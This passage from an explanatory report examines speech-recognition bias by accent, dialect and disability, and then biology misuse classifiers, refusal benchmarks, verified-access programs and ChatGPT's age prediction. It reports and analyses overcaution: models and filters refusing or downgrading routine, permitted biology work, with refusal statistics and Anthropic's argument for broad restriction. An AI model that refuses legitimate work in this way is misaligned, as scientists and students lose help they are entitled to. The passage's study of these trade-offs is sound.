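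Error rates also differ widely among people with the same label. Averaged over the eight services, one person in the severe group had a word error rate of 49.3 percent and another 77.5 percent. The figures are rough because there were so few speakers. They also leave out utterances of one or two words, so they don't show how often a recognizer misses "yes" or "stop."

GPT-4o sometimes transcribed severely dysarthric English as another language. When Alsayegh and Masood added an instruction to transcribe English speech word for word, its error rate for severely dysarthric speakers fell from 60.1 to 52.9 percent. A short instruction worked about as well as a longer one that described dysarthria. The Gemini models switched to other languages less often, and the instructions did not consistently help them.

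Training a recognizer on a particular person's voice can help more. Alsayegh and Masood cite earlier work in which this reduced the word error rate by about 37 percent. The same reduction from 52 percent would still leave about one error for every three words. The person would also have to record samples first, which can be tiring for someone with a speech disorder.

### Dialects and accents

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the error rates were roughly twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers.

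Pronunciation explains part of such gaps. Speakers of African American English often drop the last consonant of a word like "cold" or say "-in" for "-ing." Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, ran an older open-source recognizer on 34 hours of interviews from Washington, D.C., and found that these two features raised the word error rate by only about 2 to 4 percentage points. The rest of a large gap must come from other causes, such as grammar, vocabulary, recording conditions and a shortage of similar speech in the training data.

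In April 2026, Ginjala and colleagues compared nine newer recognizers on about 43,000 recordings. They measured fairness by dividing the highest word error rate of any group by the lowest, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal error rates. Whisper large-v3 had the highest ratio across six English accents, at 5.34. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which includes a pretrained language model, had the lowest, at 1.82, and its error rates ranged from 4.4 to 8.0 percent depending on the accent.

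Much of Whisper's gap came from words that nobody had said. The table compares its three versions on 511 recordings of Indian-accented English.

| Whisper version | Word error rate, Indian accent | Inserted words per 100 spoken | Word error rate, all accents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 17.6% | 3.2 | 16.6% |
| Medium | 13.2% | 1.5 | 12.6% |
| Large-v3 | 19.0% | 9.6 | 11.0% |

Upgrading from the medium version to large-v3 would lower the overall error rate but raise the rate for Indian-accented speakers by almost half. Large-v3 inserted fewer than one word per 100 for American speakers.

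About 43 percent of the insertions in Indian-accented speech were loops, in which the recognizer kept repeating a phrase. Another 48 percent were mostly small grammatical words. The remaining 9 percent changed the meaning. For example, the recognizer transcribed the end of one sentence, "just grow sea monkeys," as "just go and see what happens." This error is especially hard to catch because the transcript is fluent English.

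Ginjala and colleagues also compared ethnic groups, using recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate on all nine recognizers. On Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the rate was 8.5 percent for Black speakers and 2.8 percent for white speakers. On Whisper large-v3, the rates were 10.2 and 9.4 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Whisper's rates were closer together but higher for both groups, so an operator who looked only at the ratio between groups could choose the recognizer that was less accurate for both.

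The researchers conclude that the way a recognizer compresses sound matters more for fairness than the size of its language model, but the evidence that compression is the cause is weak. Recognizers that compressed sound less had smaller gaps between accents, but for ethnicity the order was partly reversed. The models also differed in their training data.

Tests on clean recordings can also understate the problem. When the researchers added noise, Qwen3's error rate rose from 7.8 to 11.3 percent for Indian-accented speakers but fell slightly for Canadians. When they inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the ratio for the small version of Whisper rose from 3.2 to 15.0, mainly because the error rate for African-accented speakers more than quadrupled. Whisper might therefore make far more errors on a person with an African accent who pauses often than tests of accents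 or pauses alone would predict, although artificial silence isn't quite the same as a natural pause.

### Repeating, slowing down and giving up

In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) asked 215 speakers of less common American dialects what they do when a voice system misunderstands them. The participants lived in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and along the Gulf Coast. Eighty-three percent said they repeat themselves. Of the 129 people outside Atlanta, who could choose from a more detailed list, 73 percent said they speak louder and 71 percent said they slow down.

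Some users changed their dialect. "I put on my white voice when I use it," said a participant from the Gulf Coast. Another found that speaking slowly and deliberately worked but felt awkward. Others blamed themselves. A participant from Tucson, whose first language is Navajo, described always wondering "what am I doing wrong," and one from Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), an earlier study by Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, also found that recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders.

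Half of the participants in the 2026 study listed giving up on the technology among their responses. In Tucson 80 percent did, though only 25 people took part there. Some may have meant that they abandon a single attempt. But the study included only people who still used voice technology regularly, so it missed those who had quit for good. It also had no comparison group, and speakers of standard American English repeat themselves to machines too. The survey therefore describes how being misunderstood affects people but doesn't measure how much more often it happens to them than to other speakers.

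Three-quarters of the participants said they would record voice samples to improve recognition, so developers who want more varied training data could probably find volunteers.

### Errors that reach the answer

People can repeat themselves only if they know they were misheard. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, October 2026), a study by researchers at the British bank NatWest, traced how recognition errors affected the action a banking assistant would take. The researchers recorded 90 people asking questions about spending and budgets, such as how much they had spent at a particular shop, and ran the 2,919 usable recordings through 11 recognizer setups. A language model then turned each transcript into a database request with five fields, including the time period and any filter. A request counted as correct only if all five were right.

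The next table shows word error rates, in percent, for five of the setups, averaged over clean recordings and versions with added noise, echo, other voices or telephone distortion.

| Recognizer | Non-British | Other British | Scottish | Southern English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3, longer audio | 10.2 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3, one-second chunks | 12.8 | 13.3 | 22.2 | 12.9 |
| Whisper Turbo | 14.9 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 18.2 |
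| Nemotron, original | 18.1 | 19.7 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Nemotron, further trained | 16.6 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 15.8 |

The accent with the highest error rate varied between recognizers. On Whisper Turbo, it was Southern English, the accent closest to the traditional British standard. Each group had only 20 to 26 speakers, so differences of one or two percentage points may be due to chance.

The Scottish result for Qwen3 is too large to dismiss that way. Processing the audio in one-second chunks, which lets a service start transcribing before the person has finished speaking, nearly doubled the error rate for Scottish speakers but raised it only slightly for the others. Haq and colleagues attribute accent gaps to training data and not to the recognizer's design, but here the model was the same and only the way it processed the audio had changed. An operator who tests a recognizer on complete recordings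 and then runs it in chunks could create a gap that the test did not show.

More training did help Nemotron, a smaller model from NVIDIA. After the bank trained it on financial questions in British accents, the gap between its best- and worst-served groups narrowed from 2.3 to 1.5 points. On clean recordings, the share of requests it got right rose from 75.5 to 78.2 percent.

Even on clean recordings, 21.9 percent of all requests were wrong, most often in the time period. Some of these errors may have come from the language model, because the researchers defined the correct request as the one the model produced most often in ten runs on the original text. But the recognizers also made mistakes that could have caused such errors. Only 43.3 percent of transcripts preserved the phrase "last quarter," and 56.3 percent correctly named a common retailer. Some changed "60" to "sixteen" or "six,"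 so a customer who asked about 60 days of spending would get a confident answer covering 16.

Other errors were obvious, so the customer could at least try again. In one case, the recognizer transcribed "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" as "Hi Monte Santesco last year," and the assistant took no action. Such non-responses made up 16 percent of the failures.

Across the setups, a higher word error rate usually meant fewer correct requests, with a correlation of −0.93, but which words were wrong also mattered. With another voice in the background, the chunked version of Qwen3 had a word error rate of 49.8 percent but still led to correct requests 67 percent of the time. Most of its errors were extra filler words, and it usually kept terms such as "groceries".

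A single wrong character can ruin a question in Korean, where one written syllable often carries a whole unit of meaning. In Jung and Choi's question-answering experiment, 1,206 transcripts differed from the original by exactly one character, and 88 percent of these errors were in a content word rather than a grammatical particle. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave exactly the right answer for 53 percent of these transcripts, compared with 73 percent when it received all the questions as written. Some of that difference may arise because questions that are hard to transcribe are also hard to answer.

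Mistranscribed names are a problem when a service has to look something up. Many services use retrieval, which means searching a document collection for relevant passages and giving them to the core model with the question. For *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao (2026) had synthetic voices with American, Indian, Filipino and Nigerian accents read 3,000 questions that required facts from several documents. Whisper transcribed the questions, and four retrieval methods searched for the answers. The simplest method searched once, while the most elaborate followed links between names in the documents and wrote new searches as it went.

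The table compares scores out of 100 for the original text and for the Nigerian voice, which had the highest word error rates. Losses are relative to each method's score on the original text.

| Question set | Simple search: text | Simple search: voice | Loss | Elaborate search: text | Elaborate search: voice | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA | 61.7 | 51.3 | 17% | 73.0 | 58.8 | 19% |
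| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 46.8 | 33.1 | 29% | 64.5 | 45.0 | 30% |
| MuSiQue | 28.2 | 23.9 | 15% | 38.1 | 30.9 | 19% |

Bao concludes that elaborate retrieval amplifies recognition errors, because it lost 36 to 67 percent more points than the simple method. But the elaborate method started with higher scores, and the losses are similar in proportion to those scores. It also still gave the best answers to the spoken questions, so an operator would have little reason to avoid it.

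The finding about names is stronger. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 87 to 96 percent of the questions that a method answered correctly from text but not from speech contained a mistranscribed name. Bao tried searching with several alternative transcripts and replacing each name with the most similar-sounding one in the collection. Neither closed most of the gap between text and speech. Each accent was represented by one artificial voice, so the results show how errors spread but not how well the system would serve Nigerian speakers in general.

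A simple safeguard is to ask the person to confirm the details that matter. If a speech recognizer dropped the "don't" from "Don't cancel Thursday's refill," a pharmacy service could ask "Do you want to cancel Thursday's refill?" and give the patient a chance to correct the error. The extra question takes every user a few seconds, so it makes most sense before an action that is hard to undo.

### Languages the recognizer never attempts

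The word error rate counts only speech that a recognizer has tried to transcribe, so a service can lower its reported rate by turning away speakers it would transcribe badly. Suppose 1,000 people call a service and each says the same number of words. The service supports the languages of 800 callers and transcribes them with a word error rate of 5 percent. If it turns the other 200 away, its reported rate is 5 percent. If it tries to transcribe them too and gets 80 percent of their words wrong, its reported rate is 20 percent.

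In *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) argue that a list of supported languages is a kind of language policy, even if nobody wrote it as one. Their examples include systems that switch to English when a caller speaks an unsupported language. They also point out that a listed language may be only partly supported, for example when a recognizer supports the French of Paris but not that of Senegal.

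A speech recognizer can exclude people even when it supports their language. Yoruba uses high, middle and low tones to distinguish words, and languages such as Xhosa and Zulu have click consonants. A recognizer can produce a transcript that looks nearly correct but has lost a tone or click that determined the meaning. Cunningham and colleagues recommend measuring these errors separately and asking speakers of the language to judge how serious they are. Their paper is a proposal, and they don't test how often such errors occur.

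Dialects without a standard spelling pose another difficulty because there may be no single correct transcript. Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025), in *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, ran Whisper large-v3 on Swiss German speech, which it does not officially support. Its output had a word error rate of 75 percent when compared with a transcript in Swiss German spelling, but only 24 percent when compared with a standard German version of the same sentences. The recognizer was in effect translating the dialect into standard German, which may suit an assistant but not someone who wants a record of their own words.

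### Models that take audio directly

In Jung and Choi's experiment, the model that took audio directly beat the chain that transcribed it first, but skipping the transcript explains only part of its lead. On clean recordings, the direct-audio model scored 85.0, while the chain's language model scored only 81.9 even when given the original written questions, which had no transcription errors. But in the loudest noise, the direct-audio model's score fell by 22 points and the chain's by 29.5.

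Blaschke and colleagues tested bias more directly. A speaker of both standard German and Bavarian recorded the same virtual assistant commands in each. The researchers then trained models on standard German only and tested how often the models identified what the speaker wanted. One approach used the part of Whisper large-v3 that processes sound, and the other fed Whisper's transcript to a text model.

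| Method | Standard German | Bavarian | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Directly from sound | 82.7% | 72.5% | 10.2 |
| From a transcript | 80.8% | 61.4% | 19.4 |

Skipping the transcript nearly halved the gap. In standard German, the two methods were almost equally accurate, so an operator who tested only standard German would see little reason to switch. The experiment used small models that sort commands into ten categories, so conversational models may behave differently. All the test recordings came from one person.

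Sending audio directly to a model has shown no advantage for speakers with severe dysarthria. Alsayegh and Masood tested GPT-4o and Gemini models, which take sound as input, and all of them made more errors than the best conventional recognizer. The study tested only transcription, not whether a model that misidentifies many words might still give a useful answer.

Models that take audio directly must still decide when a person has finished speaking. Five of the six systems tested by Lin and colleagues work directly from sound, and they interrupted in 13.5 to 47.9 percent of their replies. *DuplexSLA* (2026) reports that open-source models built to listen and speak at the same time handled pauses very badly unless their developers had trained them specifically to do so. Direct audio may help more when people change their minds mid-sentence, for example by asking for a flight to New York and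 then saying "make that Boston." GPT-Realtime completed 59 percent of such tasks and the chain built on Whisper completed 18 percent, although the two also used different language models.

The evidence therefore suggests that giving the core model audio directly removes some transcription errors and moves the remaining bias into that model. The developer can reduce that bias by training the model on more varied speech. But errors become harder to notice, because the model may misinterpret a question and answer it without showing a transcript in which the user could spot the wrong word.

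If an operator runs a speech recognizer alongside a model that takes audio directly, to supply text for toxicity and misuse screens, a wrong word in the transcript could still block a request that the model would have understood.

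## Misuse classifiers and age predictors that restrict the service

When a misuse classifier or an age predictor flags a user, that person usually still gets an answer, but from a weaker model or under tighter content limits. Because a downgrade does less harm than a block, an operator can apply it to many more people before the mistakes seem serious.

### How Claude Fable's biology classifier works

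Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. A day later, The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) reported on its refusals. Anthropic had deliberately set a classifier to flag almost everything to do with biology.

The classifier is a smaller AI system. Anthropic says its staff write a "constitution" that sets out which biology content to allow and which to restrict, then use those rules to develop the classifier's training data. Flagged requests go instead to an Opus model, which is less capable in biology and so gives an attacker less help. That model was Opus 4.8 at launch and is now Opus 5.

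Anthropic restricts requests that are clearly harmful and those that are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help make either a cure or a weapon. As a safety margin, it also restricts requests that are very likely harmless but resemble dual-use ones. At launch, this margin covered nearly all of biology.

A student's homework question that falls in the safety margin is a false positive, a term Anthropic also uses. A virologist's question to Fable about a virus is not a false positive, because Anthropic's policy restricts virology on Fable for everyone. The virologist has done nothing wrong but still gets the weaker model. Even a carefully measured false positive rate therefore leaves out much of the burden on working scientists.

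Software developers can also trigger the classifier. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable, on the day of its release, for help rewriting salmon in another programming language. Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA sequencing data. The service immediately flagged the request and offered Opus 4.8 instead. The task was software engineering, but the biological terms needed to describe a genomics program may have triggered the classifier. Patro had already rewritten other programs with Opus models and later finished this one, so the restriction did not prevent the work, though Fable might have been an improvement.

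### The August 2026 update

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Fable should now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and biology coursework, and give clinicians more help.

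The 85 percent figure is the drop in all fallbacks, including correct ones. Suppose the original classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks, 100 of them for requests that the policy restricts. If the new version still catches all 100, its remaining 150 fallbacks include 50 false positives, down from 900. If it catches only 60, the remaining fallbacks include 90 false positives, and 40 restricted requests now get through. Fallbacks fall by 85 percent in both cases. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement doesn't include a rate for how often the classifier misses such content.

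The update probably did more than move a threshold, because retraining on detailed examples can change which requests a classifier scores as suspicious. Balanced training data had this effect on the toxicity filter tested on dialects.

Requests in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design still often fall back to another model, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology or drug development. In the health-advice example, a question about the daily limit for paracetamol should now stay with Fable. A detailed question about how an overdose destroys liver cells might still count as toxicology, even if an emergency doctor asks it.

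The newest version, Fable 5.2, also has safeguards that limit its work in risky areas. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which the company offers only to vetted organizations. The public version therefore differs from the vetted one in its safeguards.

### What a downgrade costs

In the Claude apps, the conversation stays on Opus after a fallback until the user switches back, and a label shows which model answered. The original request remains in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it. Because the classifier also checks files and stored memory, a student's uploaded lecture notes could cause a downgrade even if the student's question alone would not. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation.

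Developers who build on Fable through its API have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, their software receives a response with a success code and a note that the model stopped. An app that does not handle the note could leave users without an answer or explanation.

Anthropic charges for biology requests that the classifier stops before the model has written anything, and charges separately for the Opus answer. It says that charging for the stopped requests disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It applies this charge in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest, which as of September 2026 included biology, but legitimate users whose requests are wrongly flagged still pay it.

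The downgrade can be hard to notice outside the apps. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports on independent evaluators who sent science questions to Fable 5. The service switched to Opus 4.8 mid-task and recorded the change in a separate log event, not in the response. A researcher who saved only the responses could have published the two models' combined results under one name.

Fable still ranked at or near the top of those tests with Opus answering the flagged questions, which suggests that the weaker model is often good enough. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The test averages over many sciences, so the gap may be larger in virology, where safeguards may intervene in most tasks. On a protein-design test, Mythos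 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards turned off, scored 82.6 percent. But a member of the public who falls back to an Opus model gets one with safeguards on, which may block the request again.

### The case for restricting almost all of biology

Anthropic begins its argument by reporting that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give an attacker capabilities they could not find elsewhere. It also cites the US Intelligence Community's judgment, in its 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably maintain active programs to develop biological and chemical weapons.

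The content of a request often cannot reveal its purpose. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make its victims' blood pressure crash. Skilled attackers know this and will describe a dangerous task as ordinary research, so a classifier that allowed everything resembling ordinary research would also allow requests from the most capable attackers.

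The possible errors also differ enormously in cost. A false positive usually gives a scientist a somewhat worse answer, while a single false negative might contribute to an epidemic. An operator can compare the two by restricting a type of request when

p × H > (1 − p) × c

where p is the chance that the request comes from an attacker, H is the expected harm of answering an attacker, and c is the cost of restricting a legitimate user. Suppose one request in ten million comes from an attacker and answering it would cause $100 million of expected harm. The left side is then $10. If a fallback costs a legitimate user $1 in lost time and quality, the operator should restrict the request, and if a complete block costs the same user $20, it should not. The numbers are invented, but they show why a cheap downgrade justifies a broader gate than a block would.

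Anthropic's practical alternative was to delay Fable for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Launching early gave the model to people in other fields, while biologists could still use the Opus models they already had. On this view, the broad restriction left nobody worse off than a delay would have.

That last step is persuasive for a temporary restriction. It weakens over time because biologists fall behind colleagues in other fields, and because the restriction should then be compared with a better classifier rather than with an unreleased model. The August update supports both sides. Anthropic narrowed the restriction within two months, as it had said it would, but the size of the reduction suggests that most of the fallbacks at launch had been for requests the company was willing to allow.

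The values of p and H are also very uncertain. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized trial that gave novices mid-2025 models to help with virology-related laboratory work. The trial found no statistically significant improvement overall, but many participants in both groups failed to finish, which made an effect hard to detect. Fable 5 is much more capable than the models in either study. Strong written answers are some evidence of danger, but the trial shows that they need not lead to laboratory success.

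### Routine tasks and concealed hazards

Wintermute and colleagues designed BioSecBench-Refusal, published in July 2026, to measure both errors in biology. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. In one routine task, the user asks for short proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. In one hazardous task, the user asks for help producing a protein whose sequence is in an attached file, and only analyzing the file shows that the protein is a toxin.

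The researchers tested 16 configurations, each combining a model with software that lets it read files and run tools. They ran every task three times per configuration. Of the 5,136 runs, 4,627 gave a usable verdict. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

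In most configurations, the provider's filter blocked more tasks than the model refused. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 percent of routine tasks and the model refused 4 percent. Such filters may screen a model's output as well as the request, and the log messages that identify a block do not show which one triggered it. Some of the 40 percent may therefore have been blocked after the request reached the model and work had begun.

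The test set exaggerates how poorly filters distinguish hazardous requests from routine ones. Its writers filled the routine tasks with alarming terms such as "pathogen" and kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, so any filter that reacts to words will mistake each kind for the other. Real attackers do not always hide their purpose so well, and much real biology sounds less alarming than the routine tasks. The results are good evidence that filters respond to surface wording, but they are not a reliable guide to how often filters would err on a typical day's requests.

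The researchers also found that configurations that refused more routine tasks tended to refuse more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. They took this as a sign that wording triggers both kinds of refusal. General strictness would produce the same pattern, because a provider that refuses most biology requests will refuse many tasks of both kinds, whatever its filter responds to.

Wintermute and colleagues do not count every refusal of a routine task as an error, because the tasks are somewhat dual-use and a developer may reasonably refuse more of them on a public chatbot than on a platform for verified scientists. But the gap between refusals of routine and hazardous tasks grew as the tasks moved from organisms that need basic laboratory precautions to those that need strict containment. Scientists who study more dangerous infections may therefore face the most restrictions without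 a matching gain in the detection of concealed threats.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the models to judge whether each task was safe to accept, without doing it. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly refused between 14.5 and 19.6 percent of hazardous tasks, compared with 13 percent when they were asked to do the work. The researchers see promise in letting models reason about the biology. But GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks also rose from 4 to 20 percent under the same instructions, so much of the change may have been greater suspicion rather than better judgment. Filters also blocked so many tasks that few of the models' own decisions were left to compare.

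Claude Opus models, versions 4.6 to 4.8, had the highest refusal rates on both sets. Opus 4.8 answered Fable's flagged requests at launch. It would usually have been an adequate substitute for a patient asking about a blood test, but a biologist doing the kind of work in this benchmark might have gone from one restricted model to another.

### Direct questions about biology

For BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues used direct questions rather than research tasks. Fifteen specialists wrote the 542 prompts. Of these, 249 concern the highest-risk topics, such as obtaining live dangerous pathogens. Another 149 cover dual-use research that the specialists would make available only to vetted scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless questions that every model should answer. They cover 24 themes, ten of which are deliberately close to dangerous ones.

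The team tested 52 models, asking each prompt ten times. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7 percent, and their refusals were concentrated in the themes near the boundary. The same two models refused 96.4 and 95.5 percent of the prompts that models should not answer for general users. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with downloadable weights, refused only 5.6 percent of those prompts.

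A repeat test of four models on July 2 gave more reason than the earlier figures to hope that a developer can stop dangerous requests without also turning away harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of high-risk and dual-use prompts that each model refused.

| Model | First test | July 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2 | 52.3 |
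| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5 | 73.5 |

In the first test, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself. In July almost all came from Google's filter, so the company had apparently added or activated a gate in the weeks between. As a result, Gemini refused far more risky prompts, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. The test shows that a developer can add a good deal of protection with little effect on ordinary questions, but not that a gate as strict as Anthropic's could be equally precise, because Gemini still answered more than a quarter of the risky prompts. Because filtering can change this quickly, an audit of a live service can be out of date within weeks.

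Weidener and colleagues compared refusals on protein-design requests that differed only in their target. Their 141 prompts form 47 sets of three. In each set, one target is a harmless human protein, one comes from a serious pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and one is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent across 19 models.

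The models that refused most often were not the best at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. The researchers measured this with Youden's J, which here is roughly the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. A model that refuses 95 percent of both has a J of zero, and so does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65 percent lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests.

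Refusals depended much more on the provider than on the country where it was based. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high on Anthropic's service as on other services, and nearly all its refusals came with the same safety-policy reason. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the effect probably comes more from the service around the models than from the models themselves.

These benchmarks also define errors differently. RefusalBench puts a request for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin in its riskiest group, where a refusal improves a model's J, while BioSecBench-Refusal classes a request for proteins that bind a cobra toxin as routine science. Either request could lead to an antidote. An operator has to decide which of these requests its policy allows before it can judge whether its gate works.

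### A vaccine project in Nigeria

After a resurgence of Lassa fever, Nigeria's government called on researchers to develop vaccines. One researcher there tried to design a vaccine with help from ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. The researcher planned to compare the genomes of virus strains circulating in the country and pick out fragments that might provoke an immune response. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their answers. DeepSeek gave much more help, and the researcher finished the design and prepared to test it.

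This is one person's account, and it does not establish whether a filter or a model imposed the limits. There is also no sign that the researcher's location played a part, but location can matter even if no gate detects it. Lassa virus requires the highest level of laboratory containment, which would put it in the riskiest group in RefusalBench, and the people who most need a vaccine live in West Africa. A gate that reacts to the names of dangerous pathogens will most affect researchers in places where those pathogens cause disease.

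An attacker could switch to DeepSeek as easily as the vaccine researcher did, which casts doubt on what the restriction achieved. In the BioTIER tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 on its own answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models were supposed to refuse. A strict filter on a leading model still restricts access to capabilities that competing models lack. That benefit shrinks as less restricted models catch up, so an operator should review a broad restriction whenever a comparable model becomes freely available.

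### Verified access for scientists

When an operator can't tell the purpose of a request from its text, it can ask who is making the request. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programs that loosen biology restrictions for people or organizations they have vetted.

In August 2026, Anthropic told biologists and chemists in *Expanding support for scientists* that they would be limited to Opus models for the time being. It was working with the US government on a program to give life scientists access to the more capable Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants. Life scientists can now apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Mythos 5.2 is open only to vetted organizations.

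A user's country has also affected access. According to Patro, the US government placed export controls on Fable and Mythos three days after Fable's release, barring Anthropic from serving anyone who was not a US citizen, including its own employees. The company could not verify every user's citizenship, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government lifted the controls after a couple of weeks of negotiations. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of US organizations. A foreign laboratory could therefore have lost access for reasons unrelated to its work or safety record.

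OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to show that the research fits their institution's mission. The institution must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person in charge of them. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses the access improperly, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health and supervised scientific education. Organizations apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model.

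OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also gives selected institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas, while still blocking help with weapons. Only institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI are eligible, and they request an application through their account representative. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

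These conditions suit the risk. Many laboratories already handle dangerous organisms under similar controls, and someone with a stolen password for an unrestricted model could do a lot of harm. But the conditions test whether an institution is well organized, which is only loosely related to whether its scientists mean well. A large pharmaceutical company can name an official in charge of insider threats and accept legal liability. A small university laboratory may struggle to do both, particularly in a poorer country, and an independent researcher has no institution to apply through. Students can get access if their university applies for them.

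Verified access therefore moves part of the error from a classifier to an application process. To measure how well that process works, an operator would need to record who applies, who is accepted and how long each decision takes, broken down by country and type of institution. It would also need to estimate roughly how many people never apply because they assume they would be rejected.

### How ChatGPT predicts age

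An age predictor restricts an account, whatever the person asks. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced one for ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20. It uses topics, hours of use, the age of the account and the user's stated age. The prediction can override the date of birth given at sign-up, and it can change over time, so an adult who has used the adult version for months may suddenly lose it.

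The under-18 version still answers questions and helps with schoolwork. It reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role-play and content that promotes extreme dieting. The January announcement also mentioned depictions of self-harm.

Without an age predictor, a child can get the adult version by typing a false date of birth. If OpenAI required proof of age from everyone, every adult would have to submit a face scan or document. With a predictor, OpenAI asks for evidence only from the people it flags, which spares most adults the trouble and the loss of privacy. The restricted version is still useful, so defaulting to it in doubtful cases does less harm than closing the account.

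OpenAI's explanations of its age predictor do not give the figures needed to calculate how many adults it wrongly restricts. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 100,000 belong to children. A predictor that catches 90 percent of the children and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults will restrict 90,000 children and 45,000 adults, so one in three restricted accounts will belong to an adult. On a service with a smaller proportion of children, that share would be higher.

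TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults who had been placed in the under-18 version. It suggested that users were more likely to be flagged if they had new accounts, used the service late at night or asked about subjects popular with teenagers. If so, a teacher preparing lessons or a nurse on night shifts might be more likely than other adults to be misclassified. These anecdotes cannot show how common such errors are.

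### Proving age with a face or a document

An outside company, Persona, runs the selfie or ID check for adults placed in the under-18 version. OpenAI says it may ask for both in Italy. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age, so an adult should need the check only once.

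In January OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always" have a quick way to restore full access. Its current help page says the availability of verification varies by account. Some ineligible accounts may not need verification because ChatGPT already treats them as adult.

Some adults will refuse the age check. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," wrote one person quoted by TechRadar, and another threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for one. If a third of the 45,000 wrongly restricted adults in the example did not complete the check, 15,000 would remain restricted. They would include people who value their privacy highly and people without an accepted document or working camera, so a count of successful appeals would miss those who object most or have the most difficulty.

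A selfie check can also be wrong, because software that estimates age from a face can be off by some years in either direction. People just over 18 are the hardest to classify. Many operators could reduce the number of children who pass by requiring an estimated age above 18, such as 21, but this would also turn away more young adults.

The figures in the next table are invented. Age estimates are assumed to have a standard deviation of three years, so about two-thirds fall within three years of the average estimate. That average is the person's true age for group A but two years too low for group B, as might happen if the software had been trained on few faces like theirs.

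| Person and outcome | Cutoff 18: group A | Cutoff 18: group B | Cutoff 21: group A | Cutoff 21: group B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16-year-old accepted as an adult | 25% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 21-year-old rejected | 16% | 37% | 50% | 75% |
| 25-year-old rejected | 1% | 5% | 9% | 25% |

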